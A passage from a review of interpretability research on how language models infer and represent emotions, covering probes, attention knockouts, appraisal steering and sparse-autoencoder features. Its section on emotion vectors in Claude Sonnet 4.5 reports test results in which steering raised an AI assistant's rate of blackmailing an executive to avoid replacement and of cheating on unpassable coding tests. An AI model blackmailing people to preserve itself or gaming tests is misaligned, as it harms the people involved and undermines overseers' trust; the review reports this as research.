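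The study shows that the route can depend on the task, but not which route information about an emotion takes, because it did not test emotion recognition separately. Its transcription task used LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech, and its questions came from MMAU, a broad benchmark of audio understanding. Further tests used spoken commands, music genres and environmental sounds.

The two audio studies don't necessarily conflict. When attention is knocked out in a five-layer window, information can still pass directly from the recording to the answer in all the other layers, so a small drop may underestimate how much information takes this route. Zhang and colleagues warn that a small effect doesn't show that a connection carries no information.

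*Finding Emotions Where They Belong* (2026) also blocks attention from emotion labels to other tokens, but as a training method. During training, the labels' attention to the audio had weakened, particularly over long distances. Randomly hiding the nearer text is meant to encourage the model to use the audio.

Audio has an advantage over written events because a speaker can say the same sentence in different emotional tones. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) used pairs of such recordings to swap hidden states at the answer position. The swaps shifted the answers towards the source recording's tone, and a difference in topic can't explain this. However, Peng and Nuchged intervened in the layer where the logit lens could best distinguish the tones, and they did not block any edges. Like the swaps between event descriptions, their swaps show what information the model can use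 at the answer position, but not where that information came from.

### How the route compares with factual recall

| | Facts | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrival at the last position** | Middle and upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J | Layers 9 to 11 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B |
| **Evidence for the arrival** | Blocked edges from the subject | Swapped and deleted sublayer outputs |
| **Evidence for the source** | Blocked edges from individual subject tokens | Attention weights |
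| **Build-up at an earlier position** | At the subject's last token | None found at the four positions before the last |

The strongest similarity is that, in both tasks, information reaches the last position through attention in the middle of the network or somewhat later. This doesn't show that the same heads move the information in both tasks, because Tak and colleagues delete the combined output of all heads, whereas the factual studies often identify individual ones.

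Emotions have no known counterpart to the enriched subject token, which is the main difference from factual recall. The full stop at the end of an event description can attend to the whole description, much as "Music" can attend to the whole name "Beats Music". Tak and colleagues therefore suspected that the description's last token might be important, and extended their tests to the last five positions of the prompt. Probes became steadily more accurate towards the last position, but the end of the description didn't stand out. Swaps and knockouts there showed no critical layer either.

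These tests can't rule out a collecting point earlier in the description. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found such points for positive and negative sentiment. They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous".

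The researchers swapped what attention heads read from the phrases about parties, while keeping the attention weights fixed. They measured how far this reduced the logit difference between the two words:

| What they swapped | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The whole phrases, including commas | 75% |
| Only the words before the commas | 38% |
| Only the commas | 37% |

A comma has no emotional meaning of its own, so the sentiment represented there must have come from the words before it. Punctuation mattered more when the phrases were further from the rest of the story. Swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases themselves when the story continued directly after the phrases, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

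Like the subject's last token, the commas hold information for later positions to read. But they seem to summarise what the prompt has already expressed, whereas the subject's last token gains facts that the prompt doesn't contain. The task is also simpler than choosing between 13 emotions. In crowd-enVENT, a comma or full stop halfway through a long description would lie outside the five positions that Tak and colleagues tested. Blocking the last position from reading punctuation, and then from reading the emotional words, would show whether information about emotion also gathers at punctuation in these descriptions.

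## Do these results track emotional meaning or emotion words?

Suppose a model is given the sentence "I was devastated when my father died", and a probe on its hidden states predicts sadness. The probe may have picked up what the sentence means, or only the word "devastated". Interventions have the same problem. If researchers copy a hidden state from this text into another prompt and the model then answers "sadness", the state may have encoded the emotional meaning of the death or just information about the word.

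In March 2026, the clinical psychologist Michael Keeman argued that earlier research couldn't separate these possibilities because its test texts name the emotion. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman compared three sets of texts:

- 80 descriptions from crowd-enVENT that contain emotion words, ten for each of eight emotions
- 96 vignettes without emotion words, 12 for each emotion, spread over three topics
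- 96 neutral texts on the same topics as the vignettes

One vignette conveys grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and an urn. Keeman (2026) later enlarged the collection to 480 texts in *AIPsy-Affect*. In the emotional version of one matched pair, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent and the brother co-signed the account.

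### Whether a text is emotional, and which emotion it conveys

Keeman trained linear probes on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without instruction tuning. The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen emotional text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one, with ties counting half:

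$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{emotional}} > s_{\text{neutral}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{emotional}} = s_{\text{neutral}})$$

If two emotional texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two neutral ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the emotional text scores higher in three of the four emotional-neutral pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The probes separated vignettes from neutral texts with an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 in every model, and reached this level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder without emotion words:

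| Model | With emotion words | Without emotion words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.987 |

Keeman concludes that models have two separable mechanisms. One detects that a text is emotionally significant and doesn't need emotion words. The other identifies which emotion it is and partly relies on emotion words, though less in larger models.

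An AUROC of 0.933 is less impressive than an accuracy of 93.3%. If it is the usual average over comparisons of one emotion with the rest, about six of the 84 vignettes for other emotions score higher for grief than a typical grief vignette does, and there are only 12 grief vignettes. The drop could also have causes other than the missing words, because members of the public wrote the crowd-enVENT texts about their own lives, whereas Keeman's vignettes are in the third person and average 116 words.

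### How surprising is a perfect score?

Keeman used cross-validation, which tests each probe on texts it was not trained on. This matters because there are only 192 texts and the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B have 2,048 dimensions, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of the texts, even a random one. On texts held out from training, random labels would give an AUROC of about 0.5, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the result.

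High dimensionality does make it easy to find any consistent difference between the two sets, emotional or not. For example, the vignettes are more vivid than the neutral texts, so a probe might detect vividness instead of emotion. To test for this, Keeman wrote 24 detailed descriptions of things like watchmaking and tidal flats, and scored them with a probe for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. The probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional and classified none as emotional.

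This makes vividness an unlikely explanation. Keeman also emphasises the contrast with the emotional vignettes, where the probe scored 0.999, but it had been trained on those vignettes, so a high score was almost guaranteed. The new descriptions also leave out personal relationships, danger, urgency and anything at stake for a person. A probe that detects people in trouble would therefore pass the test, though it is debatable whether that differs from detecting emotional significance.

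Individual words may still reveal which vignettes are emotional. VADER, a tool that rates sentiment from a list of words, gave the emotional texts in the enlarged collection significantly more negative scores than the neutral ones. The test statistic Keeman reports corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69. The strongly rated words include "death", "died" and "wrong", though none names an emotion. So the vignettes exclude emotion words but still contain some words that tend to occur in emotional situations. A classifier trained only on word counts from these texts would show how much of the perfect separation such vocabulary can explain.

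Word lists did not help identify the particular emotion, and VADER's typical score had the wrong sign for most of the emotions. A small neural classifier detected more emotion in the vignettes than in the neutral texts, but it labeled most vignettes "disgust" and classified only 5.2% correctly, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. Its seven categories can't match Keeman's eight emotions one to one, so the 5.2% probably understates its accuracy. Even so, the contrast suggests that the larger models' hidden states reflect more than obvious vocabulary.

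Topic could help the probes too. There are only four vignettes for each combination of emotion and topic. Unless the cross-validation holds out whole topics, a probe tested on one story about bereavement was probably trained on others labelled "grief". Keeman checked whether vignettes with the same emotion but different topics had more similar hidden states than vignettes with different emotions. None of 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing, but the samples were so small that the tests would probably have missed differences of the size observed.

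A better argument for shared emotional content comes from training a probe on one set and testing it on the other. Probes trained on crowd-enVENT texts with emotion words identified the emotions of the vignettes with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94, and probes trained on the vignettes reached 0.92 to 0.96 on the crowd-enVENT texts. These probes can't have relied on Keeman's style or on emotion words alone. They could still have used associations between topics and emotions, since death goes with sadness in both sets.

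### What did the patches transfer?

Keeman also copied hidden states from texts with emotion words into runs on vignettes without them. When both texts had the same emotion, 75% to 87.5% of the patches succeeded at the best layers, and when the emotions differed, all 17 succeeded in each of the three models shown. Keeman infers that the patch carries a general signal of emotional significance, which helps the model classify the vignette correctly whatever emotion the source text expressed.

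This conclusion depends on what counts as a success. The method description defines success as a shift towards the source text's emotion. By that definition, a rage state that moves the answer for a grief vignette towards "rage" has transferred a specific emotion. This would agree with Tak and colleagues' earlier swaps and contradict Keeman's interpretation, which requires the answer to move towards "grief".

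The depth of the patches is another reason for doubt. In Llama 3 8B, patches between different emotions worked best at layer 26 of 32. Replacing the whole hidden state at the last position also removes the information about the vignette stored there. To recover the vignette's emotion, the model would have to attend to the text again in the last six layers, but attention to the text had little effect that late in the small Llama that Tak and colleagues studied.

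Even if the patches improved classification, emotional significance might not be the reason. The copied state comes from a prompt with the same instruction and solved examples, so it also carries information about the task. Patching in states from neutral texts would test this. If they helped as much, the benefit would come from the task context. Reporting how often the model gives the source's emotion, the vignette's emotion or a third one would resolve the ambiguity about success. The samples also need to be larger, since the patches between texts with the same emotion involved only eight pairs.

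Knockouts lowered accuracy more on texts without emotion words. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, deleting a single layer's attention output lowered accuracy by more than 20% for 12 of the 16 layers on the vignettes, but for only one layer on the texts with emotion words. Keeman takes this as evidence that the model needs more of its layers to classify an emotion from the situation alone. But if the correct emotion scores only slightly higher than the others on these harder texts, almost any disturbance could change the answer.

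### Do earlier datasets always name the emotion?

Not every description in crowd-enVENT marks the target emotion in words, as the criticism in *AIPsy-Affect* assumes. Among the examples that Tak and colleagues quote, those about the housemate with the knife and the strawberry cobbler contain no emotion word. Their results therefore can't depend on emotion words in every text, but they may in many, especially because texts that name the emotion are easier to classify and more likely to pass the filter for correct answers. Separate results for texts with and without emotion words would show how much the findings depend on those words.

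Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, provide a closer comparison because the writer and style don't change along with the words. They trained probes to distinguish six emotions in several datasets, including crowd-enVENT and a version of it that apparently hides the emotion words. On that version, the best accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.75 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.80 to 0.70 in Llama 3.2 1B. If it does hide the emotion words, they make a moderate difference, and the rest of the description provides most of the information.

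The same study found that the prompt affects where the emotion becomes readable. For tweets, probes on the last position of Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded an accuracy of 0.57 without an instruction, but reached 0.81 when the prompt asked for the emotion. The tweets themselves were the same, so the presence of an emotion word doesn't guarantee that the emotion is easy to read from the last position. But a longer version of the instruction gave almost no benefit, so the wording matters as well as the task.

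Maheswaran and Desarkar also computed a vector for each emotion from one dataset and used it to classify texts from another, with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that the vectors capture something common to the datasets, though emotion words could be part of it. In their patching experiments, only swapping whole hidden states worked well. Swapping attention or MLP outputs had little success even across five layers, unlike in the study by Tak and colleagues.

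### Good news, bad news and the words that signal them

Venkatesh tests whether models respond to valence, meaning how positive or negative something is, by comparing acceptance with rejection, so that the outcome changes but the topic doesn't. Venkatesh counts a flip when, compared with a neutral message, good news makes the model favour words such as "congratulations" more and bad news makes it favour them less. The flip rates were 69% in Llama 3.2 1B, 80% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 85% in Qwen2.5 3B.

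These figures add almost nothing to what we know from how well each model handles good and bad news separately. Llama responded in the right direction to 79% of the good news and 88% of the bad news. If the two were independent, Llama would get both right in 0.79 × 0.88, or 70%, of cases. The same calculation gives 79% and 85% for the Qwen models. The flip test does rule out a response to the topic alone, which would go in the same direction for both messages, but not a response to the words "accepted" and "rejected".

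Venkatesh acknowledges that distinctive words could explain why the effect of bad news seemed to peak in earlier layers than the effect of good news. One of the prompts, in which the bad news is that biopsy results "came back positive", would be useful for testing this, because a model that relied on the usual associations of "positive" would get it wrong. Results for many such prompts would separate the effect of words from the effect of meaning better than the average over all prompts.

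The asymmetry itself is doubtful, partly because of how Venkatesh defines the peak and partly because other methods don't reproduce it. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in six Gemma 2 models and applied the logit lens to them at each layer. In the 2B and 9B models, the names of positive emotions ranked higher at first, even after controls for word frequency. In the last layer, the names of negative emotions ranked higher in all six models. These logit lens results don't directly refute a patching result. But Camporese also found a different pattern when steering Qwen3 8B in *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, with positive emotion depending on layers 12 to 16 and negative emotion on a much wider range.

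### When the words and the meaning disagree

Some of the valence that researchers find in hidden states is already present in the embeddings of individual words, and later layers strengthen it. Hollowell built emotion vectors from Gemma 2's embedding table, without running the model. The main axis of these vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at about 0.5, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for vectors from about two thirds of the way through the network.

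The layers can also reverse a word's sentiment when the word is negated. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues found that a single direction in the hidden states captures much of the difference between positive and negative sentiment. One way to find this direction is to subtract the average state at negative adjectives from the average state at positive ones. They measured where the states at negated words fall along this direction in GPT-2 small. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" start out negative and become positive after a few layers. Between layers 1 and 10, 78% to 100% of 27 negated words changed sign, depending on how the researchers computed the direction.

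The sentiment direction also affects the model's answers. Tigges and colleagues selected movie reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, then removed the direction from every position in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost half of the total drop, so sentiment gathers at punctuation in movie reviews too, not only in invented stories about parties.

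A model can compute the right meaning and still base its answer on words. *How Language Models Process Negation* reports that openly available models often answer questions about negation wrongly even though some of their components process it correctly. Attention in late layers promotes simple shortcuts, and removing that attention greatly improves accuracy. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert report in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* that models use both meaning and words when they rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment. Attention and MLP sublayers combine a representation of the requested sentiment with the emotionally loaded words of the original.

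Emotion inference needs a similar test, using descriptions whose emotion words suggest the wrong label. "I was terrified until the doctor told me the lump was harmless" mentions fear, but the event ends in relief. If a hidden state from this text made the model answer "relief" for another description, the word "terrified" could not explain the transfer.

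## What happens when the emotion representations are changed?

Steering is more selective than swapping a whole hidden state, which can't show which part of the state changed the answer. Researchers change a hidden state by adding a vector that represents one property, then check whether the output changes as expected for that property. For emotions, psychology provides predictions specific enough to test.

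### Appraisals

According to appraisal theory, people's emotions result from how they evaluate a situation. Suppose a family heirloom breaks. Someone who dropped it is likely to feel guilt, and someone who watched a careless guest drop it is likely to feel anger. If an earthquake knocked it off the shelf, sadness is more likely. All three events are unpleasant, but they differ in who, if anyone, is responsible. People feel both guilt and pride about things they did themselves, but the events that lead to pride are pleasant.

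The writers in crowd-enVENT rated their events on scales like these, from 1 to 5. The writer who described the strawberry cobbler gave 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, which is how responsible someone else was. The writer who described the housemate with the knife gave 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency, and labelled the emotion fear. Anger in this dataset also tends to combine low pleasantness with high other-agency, so these two appraisals alone can't separate all 13 emotions.

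### Adding one appraisal at a time

Tak and colleagues used the ratings to find a vector for each appraisal in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. For appraisal $a$, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the writer's rating from the hidden state $x$ at the last position:

$$\hat{r}_a = v_a^{\top} x + b_a$$

The vector $v_a$ is the direction in which the predicted rating rises fastest. But appraisals go together in the data, so the vector for pleasantness may also point partly towards low other-agency. To separate them, Tak and colleagues collected the vectors of all the other appraisals in a matrix $V_{-a}$, subtracted the part of $v_a$ that those vectors can reproduce, and added the remainder to the hidden state at a chosen strength $\beta$:

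$$z_a = \left(I - V_{-a}(V_{-a}^{\top}V_{-a})^{-1}V_{-a}^{\top}\right)v_a, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \beta\,\frac{z_a}{\|z_a\|}$$

A negative $\beta$ lowers the appraisal. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the pleasantness vector is (0.4, 0.3), and the other-agency vector is (0, 0.5). Adding the pleasantness vector, scaled to a length of 5, raises the predicted pleasantness by 2.5 points but also raises other-agency by 1.5. Projecting out the other-agency direction leaves (0.4, 0). Adding this vector, scaled to the same length, raises pleasantness by 2 points and leaves other-agency unchanged.

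The remainder depends on which other appraisals are in the set. The writers also rated unpleasantness, and including it would probably remove much of the pleasantness vector. The method holds only the regressions' predictions constant, and later layers may process the added vector differently from the regressions.

### Which emotions rise and fall?

The table shows how the model's labels changed when Tak and colleagues steered its middle layers. The first six rows describe layer 9, and the last two describe a pattern across layers 9 to 11.

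| Pleasantness | Other-agency | Change in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | – | More joy and pride |
| Lowered | – | More sadness, guilt and anger |
| – | Raised | More anger |
| – | Lowered | More guilt |
| Raised | Raised | More joy |
| Lowered | Raised | More anger |
| Raised | Lowered | More pride, no joy |
| Lowered | Lowered | More guilt and fear, no anger |

The combinations are the most informative rows. A vector that only made the text seem more positive could raise joy and pride together, but it wouldn't make joy disappear when other-agency falls. Predictability had a similar effect. When Tak and colleagues made events more pleasant and less predictable, labels moved from pride to surprise. When they made events less pleasant and less predictable, fear increased relative to anger.

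In early layers, the same method gave results that made no psychological sense. Strongly raising pleasantness there reduced joy and pride. Tak and colleagues suggest that either the middle layers overwrite early changes or the early layers don't yet represent appraisals linearly. The second explanation fits better, because overwriting would cancel the effect rather than reverse it. Their regressions also predicted the ratings poorly in early layers, so the vectors found there may not capture the appraisals at all.

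Steering with the appraisal vectors had much less effect in late layers. Tak and colleagues compared these vectors with the ones their linear probes had learned for each emotion. In early layers, the pleasantness vector pointed in a similar direction to the vectors for pleasant emotions, but the similarity faded from about layer 10 and was close to zero by the end of the model. Changing pleasantness in a late layer therefore no longer moves the hidden state towards joy, and few layers remain that could convert the change into joy. Adding an emotion's own vector, however, worked much better after layer 9 than before it.

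These results suggest that the model first appraises an event and then derives the emotion, but Tak and colleagues concede that appraisals may be "merely correlated" with emotions or that emotions may influence appraisals instead. By layer 9, the hidden state may already contain "joy". Since joyful events get high pleasantness ratings, a regression could predict pleasantness by detecting joy, and adding the pleasantness vector would then add joy directly. The projection doesn't prevent this, because it removes other appraisals but not emotions.

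Fitting each appraisal within a single emotion would reduce the problem. Some frightening events have a human cause, like the housemate, and others don't, like a storm. An other-agency vector fitted only to descriptions labelled "fear" couldn't be based on the difference between fear and anger in the labels. If adding it still turned sadness into anger, the case for appraisals as an intermediate step would be stronger.

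### Deleting emotion features

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, mainly tested what happens when something is missing from the hidden state, whereas steering adds something to it. They used 9,870 texts from four collections, including crowd-enVENT, and seven models from the Gemma and Llama families with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The models had to choose between anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

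To split the hidden states into parts, they used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a hidden state $h$ into a long list of feature activities $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the state from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the state. Shu and colleagues searched for the features that matter for each emotion in four steps:

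1. Keep features that are active in at least 1% of the texts and are among the 10% most active for that emotion.
2. Set each one to zero at the last position and measure how much the emotion's logit changes.
3. Discard features that affect all six emotions about equally.
4. Delete the strongest remaining features together, adding more until the combined effect levels off.

An average of about 251 features per model remained, or 3.3 per layer and emotion. Fear needed about 34 features, each with an average effect of 1.04 on its logit, while disgust needed about 72, with an average effect of 0.28.

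Shu and colleagues then deleted all of an emotion's features from one layer at a time. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting them from the earliest layers that had such features changed fewer than 20% of the correct predictions, but deleting them from the last layers changed up to about 80%.

Disgust was hard to separate from anger. Across models, an average of 12% of the features in either emotion's set belonged to both (a Jaccard index of 0.12). The two sets also tended to be active on the same texts, with a correlation of 0.48. When Shu and colleagues copied disgust features into a model's run on another text, the model's answer often changed to anger.

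This may help explain why the models recognise disgust poorly, but it isn't necessarily a defect, because someone disgusted by a colleague's cruelty is probably angry too, and the datasets allow only one label. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate how models represent the emotions from ambiguity in the labels.

Multiplying the disgust features by eight raised the average F1 score for disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6. The F1 score combines the share of an emotion's texts that the model identifies with the share of its answers for that emotion that are correct. The effect depended on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same multiplication raised the score from 0.49 to 0.62 at layer 27 but lowered it to 0.29 at layer 30. Strongly amplifying the surprise features made the model worse at recognising nearly all emotions, because these features are also weakly active on texts about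 other emotions.

Training a separate multiplier for each feature worked better. The score rose from 0.42 to 0.68 for disgust and from 0.32 to 0.47 for surprise, and the average over all six emotions rose from 0.60 to 0.70. Some of this gain probably comes from learning how these datasets assign labels, because on two other datasets the averages rose only from 0.41 to 0.46 and from 0.43 to 0.49.

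### Why the effect grows with depth

Tak and colleagues deleted the outputs of single sublayers in the small Llama, and this did the most damage in the middle layers. When Shu and colleagues deleted features from the accumulated hidden state in Gemma, the damage was greatest at the end. These results are compatible because the two studies deleted different things.

Suppose "fear" ends up scoring 5 points higher than the next-highest option, and the model builds this lead in four stages. For simplicity, assume that the amount each stage adds doesn't depend on the earlier stages.

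| Stage | Added to the lead | Lead so far | Final lead without this stage's addition | Final lead if the lead so far is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Middle | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Late | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Last | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0 |

Deleting what one stage adds does the most damage in the middle stages, where the model adds the most. Deleting the accumulated lead does more damage the later it happens, because less computation remains to rebuild it. The swaps by Tak and colleagues fit this pattern. In late layers, swapping whole hidden states still worked, but swapping attention outputs no longer did.

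The rise towards 80% therefore shows that the selected features contain more and more of what determines the answer, not that Gemma infers fear in its last layers. Differences between the models may also contribute, since Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and the small Llama has 16.

Shu and colleagues also deleted an emotion's features in one layer, then restored the normal activity of its features in the next layer that had features for that emotion. This recovered 73% to 105% of the lost logit for fear and 51% to 75% for disgust. They describe this as a sequential pathway, but features in successive layers may partly describe the same vector as it passes through the residual stream. Restoring the later features would then bring back the fear signal even if the layers in between did not process it.

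### Expressing an emotion on request

A model can also write in an emotional style that the event doesn't suggest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied this ability in Llama 3.2 3B. They took 160 everyday situations and gave each a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, which produced 480 event descriptions without explicit emotion words. The model had to reply to each event in each of six emotions. In one example, a team's ideas lead to a successful product launch and the instruction is "Always reply in anger".

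The instruction supplies the emotion here, so the experiment tests how the model expresses an emotion, not how it infers one. The two tasks may require some of the same components, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

To find a vector for each emotion, the researchers took the hidden states from the six replies to the same event and subtracted their average from each, which removes most of what the event contributes. They then averaged each emotion's differences over all events to get its vector. Next, they looked for MLP neurons whose output points along a vector and for attention heads whose removal reduces the hidden state's component along it. Deleting two to four of these neurons per layer caused most of the drop in that component, while deleting random ones had little effect.

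This test favours the chosen neurons by design, because Wang and colleagues selected them for adding to the hidden state along the emotion vector, then measured how much of that vector was missing without them. The model's replies are better evidence. For each emotion, the researchers assembled a circuit of up to 560 neurons and attention heads and shifted their activity towards its typical value for that emotion, without any instruction in the prompt.

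| Method in Llama 3.2 3B | Replies in the intended emotion |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 98.96% |
| Adding the emotion vector to the hidden state | 91.22% |
| Shifting the circuit's activity | 99.65% |

The circuit outperformed the vector mainly on surprise, where success rose from 67.71% to 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched the emotion, but not whether the reply made sense, so these figures don't measure whether strong interventions made the text worse in other ways.

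The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (average overlap 0.056) but many attention heads (overlap 0.454). Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads pass on general emotional context and the neurons add what is specific to each emotion.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Both Llama studies used short answers from small models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines Anthropic's much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5, including how emotion vectors affect its decisions in longer tasks.

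The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "blissful", "desperate" and "calm". For each word, the model was told to write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, never using the word or its direct synonyms. They averaged the hidden states in each story from the 50th token on, then averaged the results over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean of all emotions. They then removed the directions that explain half of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues. They took most of their measurements from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

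The resulting vectors respond to situations that don't name an emotion. A message about a daughter's first steps activates the "happy" vector, and one about a break-in activates "afraid". In a more controlled test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the activation of the "terrified" vector in late layers but had no clear effect in early ones.

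The Tylenol test matters because a method that ignores word order can also succeed on similar stories. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context, and averaged them over stories that another model had written under the same instruction. These averages distinguished each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Stories about grief share vocabulary even if they never mention grief. Word associations can't easily explain the Tylenol result, though, because there a single digit makes a cheerful message alarming.

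The vectors mostly track the emotion that matters for the next piece of text, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that they store a lasting mood for any character. The vectors' activity just before Claude's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional tone, compared with 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message. Separate vectors represented the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, and they worked the same way whether the speaker was the user, Claude or a character called "Person 1".

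### What steering changed

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested Claude's stated preferences between pairs of activities. They scored the activities with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to half of the activities raised their ratings by an average of 212 points, so an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered the ratings by 303 points, which would reduce an even chance to 15%. Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose natural activation was most closely related to Claude's preferences also changed those preferences the most.

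They then steered Claude in tests of harmful behaviour. In a blackmail test, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an earlier version of the model here because the final version recognised too often that it was being tested and never resorted to blackmail. Steering strengths are fractions of the hidden state's typical length.

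| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added at 0.05 | 72% |
| "Desperate" subtracted at 0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm" added at 0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted at 0.05 | 66% |

In another experiment, Claude had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. Raising the "desperate" vector's strength from −0.1 to +0.1 increased how often Claude cheated from about 5% to 70% of runs. In one example with the vector added, Claude's written reasoning showed no obvious sign of emotion.

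The effects depend on more than whether an emotion is positive or negative. Adding "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Adding anger made it more common up to a strength of about 0.025, but at higher strengths the rate fell because Claude revealed the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, while subtracting them made its replies harsher.

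Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles how a person acts when feeling an emotion and that depends on internal representations of that emotion. They don't conclude that Claude feels anything. The same vectors also represent the emotions of fictional characters and users, and human emotions involve a body and usually persist over time. The researchers' experiments don't address subjective experience, and the researchers leave open whether a machine could have it.

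### Influence and normal use

A successful steering experiment shows that the model's output responds to a vector. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on that vector to reach its answer. To a first approximation, the contribution of a vector to an answer is

$$\text{contribution} = a \times w$$

where $a$ is how much of the vector the hidden state contains and $w$ is how strongly the answer responds to each unit of it. Steering sets $a$ to a value the researcher chooses, so it can show that $w$ isn't zero. Normal use also depends on the value of $a$ in an ordinary run.

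Suppose each unit of a self-agency vector raises "guilt" over "sadness" by 0.5 points. For a description of a forgotten birthday, "guilt" leads by 2 points. The description contains 0.2 units of self-agency, which contribute only 0.1 points of that lead. The rest comes mainly from the model's association of forgotten birthdays with guilt. Adding 6 units while the model processes a description of a funeral contributes 3 points and could change its answer from "sadness" to "guilt". The steering works as appraisal theory predicts, even though the model hardly uses self-agency to label the birthday. Strong steering can also create a hidden state that never occurs in normal use, so its effects may not show how the model normally labels emotions.

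Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B expressed each of six emotions in 84% to 96% of replies when the prompt instructed it to. Adding the emotion vectors instead worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. Whatever the reason, the instruction must do something that adding the vector at the same strength doesn't. A failed steering experiment therefore can't show that a model is unable to express an emotion, and a successful one can't show how the model normally does so.

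Averages can also hide failures on individual inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites evidence that a standard kind of steering vector shifts behaviour in the wrong direction on 30% to 50% of inputs. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), these vectors work best when the differences between the training examples all point in a similar direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) can also use how well the examples separate to predict whether steering will work, but leaves open whether the model uses that separation. For the appraisal experiments, it would help to know how many individual descriptions changed as the theory predicts, not only how the overall shares of the labels changed.

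Removing a representation from an ordinary run is a better test of whether the model normally uses it. Shu and colleagues did this by deleting features, and found that correct answers often depend on them. However, the features with the largest effects are in late layers, where they may represent an answer the model has already reached, so deleting them shows little about how the model reached it.

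The evidence from Claude falls between these two kinds. Subtracting the "desperate" vector lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to zero, and versions of the prompt that naturally activated the vector more also led to more blackmail. The representation therefore plausibly contributes to blackmail even without steering, although Sofroniew and colleagues stress that many other factors must be involved. But subtracting a fixed amount can push the hidden state past neutral to something like the opposite of desperation. Setting the vector's activity to its average over ordinary conversations would remove only what is specific to the scenario. The same test could be used for appraisals. If setting the self-agency signal at layer 9 to its average turned "guilt" into "sadness", that would show that the model needs the signal to tell the two apart.

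## When does a knockout or a patch mislead?

A knockout can leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses the blocked connection. A patch can produce exactly the predicted answer through a computation that never happens on ordinary text. Both problems affect the experiments on facts and emotions.

### Relays around a blocked connection

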